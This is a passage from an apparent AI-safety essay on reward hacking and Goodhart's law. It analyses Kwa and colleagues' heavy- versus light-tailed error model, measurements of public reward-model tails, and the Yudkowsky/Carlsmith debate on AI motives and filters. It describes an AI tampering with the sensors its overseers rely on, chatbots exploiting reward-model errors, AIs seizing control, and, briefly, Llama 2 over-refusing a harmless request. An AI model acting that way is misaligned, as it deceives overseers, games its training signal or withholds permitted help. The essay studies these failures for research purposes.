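U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε,

so even a perfect search for the highest score loses at most 2ε. Jenner and Treutlein worry about a different kind of error, which is tiny in ordinary cases and enormous in a few. Their example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A score that depends on how things look would be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong there.

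Jenner and Treutlein also doubt that faces are a good comparison. An image generator succeeds by producing typical faces, but an AI that is supposed to outperform people has no typical examples to copy. The obvious alternative is to search for whatever a learned model scores highest, and they point out that the image a face detector scores highest is not a face.

One answer is that nobody uses a face generator this way. Setting the random inputs of one well-known generator to their most probable values produces an ordinary human face. But this answer only helps when a typical result is good enough, and someone who wants an excellent essay isn't looking for the most probable one.

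The face detector is also a slightly unfair test, because its score measures confidence that an image is a face. Once an image is plainly a face, it makes little sense to ask for a more face-like one, and the labels never defined what that would be. Futures, however, can be better or worse, and a system that chooses between them needs a score that still ranks them correctly near the top. Grace's portraits provide no evidence about whether a learned score can do this.

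People are also much better at recognising faces than at recognising good futures. They can spot nearly every bad portrait, and a bad portrait does almost no harm. A plan may look good because an optimiser selected it for looking good, and carrying it out may be irreversible. Developers could give low scores to plans that people disagree about or feel unsure of. This would help with obvious uncertainty but not with the hacked sensors, because people would feel sure that all was well.

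Grace's argument is strong against the claim that values are too complicated for a model to learn, but weaker against the claim that people can't correctly label the unusual cases a powerful search would find.

### Two kinds of error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when an imperfect score is dangerous in a simple model:

U = V + X,

where U is the score, V is the true value and X is an error that has nothing to do with V. In one version, optimisation means keeping only the answers that score at least t, and then raising t.

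The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is light-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x falls at least as fast as some exponential as x grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every exponential.

Suppose the true value of answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One scorer has light-tailed error that follows the same bell curve, so nearly all its scores are somewhat wrong. A second scorer is exactly right about 99% of answers, but for the other 1%, its error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. The table uses these invented figures to show the average true value of the answers that pass each threshold.

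| Minimum score | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.21 |

The heavy-tailed scorer, which is right 99% of the time, is a better guide than the light-tailed scorer under mild selection but nearly useless under strong selection. Answers with a true value near 10 are so rare that almost every answer it scores at 10 has a huge error. With light-tailed error, a huge error is as unlikely as a huge true value, so a score of 10 most likely combines about five points of true value with about five points of error. The light-tailed scorer would give scores that high to fewer than one in a trillion answers, compared with about one in 10,000 for the heavy-tailed scorer.

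Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns in general. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with V's, stronger selection eventually brings the average true value back to where it started. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, stronger selection raises the average true value without limit.

They use "catastrophic" to mean that the optimisation achieved nothing. The selection model can't produce a result worse than no selection, because a higher true value always makes an answer more likely to pass. So it can't represent the disasters Yudkowsky has in mind, which require high scores to go together with harm.

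A drift penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed score errors. Suppose a chatbot's answers have a score error of at least x with probability 1/x², and training raises that probability to 10/x. The average score rises by at least about 10 points. The KL divergence from the original chatbot is about 0.08 when x is 1,000, and 0.00015 when x is a million. The chatbot can therefore gain the same reward with almost no measured drift by exploiting larger errors less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that such chatbots exist, but they don't prove that training would find them, and they think training is more likely to increase both reward and drift.

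A stricter limit would work better. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same model, suggests capping how many times more likely training can make any action. With a cap of ten, a failure the original chatbot produced once in a million answers could occur at most once in 100,000. The cap also limits improvement, since an excellent answer the original chatbot almost never gave would stay rare.

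### When errors depend on quality

The weakest part of the model, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that errors are independent of true value. Without it, even light-tailed errors can make optimisation fail. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If it affects every answer, answers that score t have an average true value of t/5, which keeps rising with t. Now remove the error from all answers except the mediocre ones, with true values between −1 and 1. The scorer is more accurate, but the average true value of the selected answers never rises above 1, because overrated mediocre answers greatly outnumber excellent ones among the highest scores.

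Optimising a reward can also make a chatbot's answers worse than they were before training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a reward as a mixture of an answer's true acceptability and some spurious feature. Suppose each counts for half. One answer has a 0.8 chance of being acceptable and lacks the feature, so its reward is 0.4. Another has a 0.3 chance of being acceptable but has the feature in full, so its reward is 0.65. A chatbot that began by giving each answer half the time would be acceptable 55% of the time, and training would push that towards 30%. The reward could still have looked accurate beforehand if the feature usually accompanied good answers in the training data. Length and flattery can be such features in real preference data.

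### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chatbot. The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts were close to a bell curve, which suggests light tails. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had light tails too.

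They also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 1.9 points above the chatbot's average, but the chatbot's chance of writing it was about e^−1340. Producing it even 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot's normal output and raise the average score by a few hundredths of a point. Choosing high-scoring answers from the normal output would raise the average far more for the same divergence.

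Later work is consistent with this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that common public reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so the experimenters had to add heavy tails artificially to study them. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail separately for each prompt and choose answers more cautiously where it is heavy, which worked better than using one rule for every prompt. But they call a tail heavy when many answers crowd near the maximum score, so their results don't directly test Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

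These measurements are reassuring about methods that choose among a chatbot's ordinary answers. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which changes the answers the chatbot gives, and weaker still about unconstrained search. A sample of 16,000 texts will almost never contain a failure that occurs once in a billion, let alone one with probability e^−1340. The measurements also describe the tail of the reward, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that the errors within it are light-tailed too.

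### Which optimisers reach the bad inputs?

How an AI makes decisions matters as much as how accurate its concepts are. The same error in a reward model may be harmless when a program picks the best of a few ordinary answers but ruinous when it searches without a drift penalty. A system that has learned a concept and acts on it may not search for errors. Someone who wants a friend doesn't look for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of friendship, and would probably avoid a pill that did so. Similarly, an AI that cares about honesty has no obvious reason to look for actions that its idea of honesty misclassifies. But an AI that generates a million plans and carries out the one it scores highest will tend to find such errors even if it isn't looking for them.

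Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take the pessimistic view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour, and that a superintelligent AI could bring about the world it most wanted, which would be almost worthless to people. Yudkowsky has since said that the book doesn't rely much on the older picture of an AI that lacks only one or two human values, because current methods are too crude to come that close. The expected failure is that an AI's values look roughly right on the training data but are best satisfied by outcomes its developers never wanted. A reward model that scores gibberish above good answers has much the same problem.

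In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) finds it plausible that current methods produce strange motives, and grants that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would ruin the future. But Carlsmith argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize control in the situations it actually meets, not one they could trust with that much power.

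To show why this is easier, Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI could still behave honestly in every case that matters, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can trust each other. Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs, which takes a less exact concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible. An honest person uses honesty as a filter rather than looking for the most honest action available. They rule out dishonest actions and choose among the rest for other reasons.

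The history of toxicity classifiers shows a limit to this argument. Comment sections that blocked everything above a certain Perspective score were using it as a filter, and trolls still got past it. They needed only a score below the threshold, not the lowest possible one. Suppose a filter wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent. If a planner proposes ten harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 0.1%. If it proposes 100,000, at least one is almost certain to get through.

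Carlsmith recognises this problem, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that strongly wants some outcome and won't lie may find a harmful way to achieve it without lying. Carlsmith's remedies include restricting what the AI can do, so that fewer harmful plans are available, and giving its refusals enough weight. An AI that sincerely objects to a kind of harm may also differ from a troll facing a filter, because it doesn't want to get around its own objection. It is still unclear whether training can reliably produce that kind of AI.

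Carlsmith's evidence for optimism is that the AI models of 2025 usually behaved well even in situations unlike their training. That is real evidence, and Carlsmith is right that pessimists count strange failures while ignoring ordinary successes. But this good behavior mostly shows that the models classify new situations well enough when nobody is searching for mistakes. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent AIs with strange motives and wants researchers to find an alternative.

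### A missing concept or a poor readout

A reward model turns a text into thousands of internal numbers, and its last layer turns those numbers into a score. If the internal numbers distinguish good answers from bad ones but the last layer uses them poorly, the model has learned the concept and the fault is in the last layer. If they don't distinguish the two, replacing the last layer can't fix the score.

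A strange text with a high score doesn't settle whether the classifier learned the concept of toxicity. People clearly have the concept of a face, but an image designed to excite the face-detecting cells in someone's brain as much as possible might look nothing like one. Carlsmith notes that current models produce reasonable pictures of cats when asked for the most cat-like image. Searching directly for the image that a network most confidently classifies as a cat might give a very different result. Carlsmith leans towards the direct search as the better test of what happens under maximisation, but nobody knows how people would do on a similar test.

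Researchers could test more directly whether a fooled reward model never learned the concept or learned it but failed to use it in its score. They would replace the model's last layer, train only the new layer on some of the texts that fooled the model, and test the result on a different kind of attack. If it resisted gibberish after training only on typos, the earlier layers probably already contained the information it needed. Researchers should repeat the test on a network with random parameters to check how much the new layer can learn on its own.

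Researchers could also train two last layers on the same internal numbers, using a separate half of the preference data for each. They would then search for gibberish that fools one layer and score it with the other. If it fooled only the first, that would suggest a fault in that layer. If it fooled both, the fault would more likely lie in the internal numbers, although a bias shared by both halves of the data could have the same effect.

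The simplest check is to ask the language model that the reward model was built from whether people would prefer the gibberish to GPT-5's answer. If it answers no, the knowledge was there before the preference training, and the reward model either lost it or failed to use it. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might contain knowledge that its answers don't show.

Existing experiments point to faults in different places. When Gröndahl and colleagues deleted the spaces between words, word-based classifiers failed because they lost the necessary information before they could apply any concept. Llama 2 refused to discuss killing in a video game even though it had detected the harmless context, which looks more like a poor readout. PPLM's tiny classifier could steer GPT-2 away from toxic text, so the internal states it read must have contained something close to the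 concept of toxicity. Ono and colleagues' method improved results greatly by allowing for errors in the last layer alone, which suggests that the problem was at least partly in the readout.

Howe and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. If the classifiers had a general ability to ignore nonsense and the only problem was that their scores reflected it poorly, training on nonsense at the end of a text should also have protected them against nonsense at the beginning.

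A chatbot in training learns only from the classifier's score, so a concept that the classifier has learned doesn't help the chatbot unless it affects the score. If the classifier has learned the concept, the repair might need only a new last layer, trained on a few thousand well-chosen labels. But a missing concept might require more pretraining, a different model, or labels that people don't yet know how to provide.
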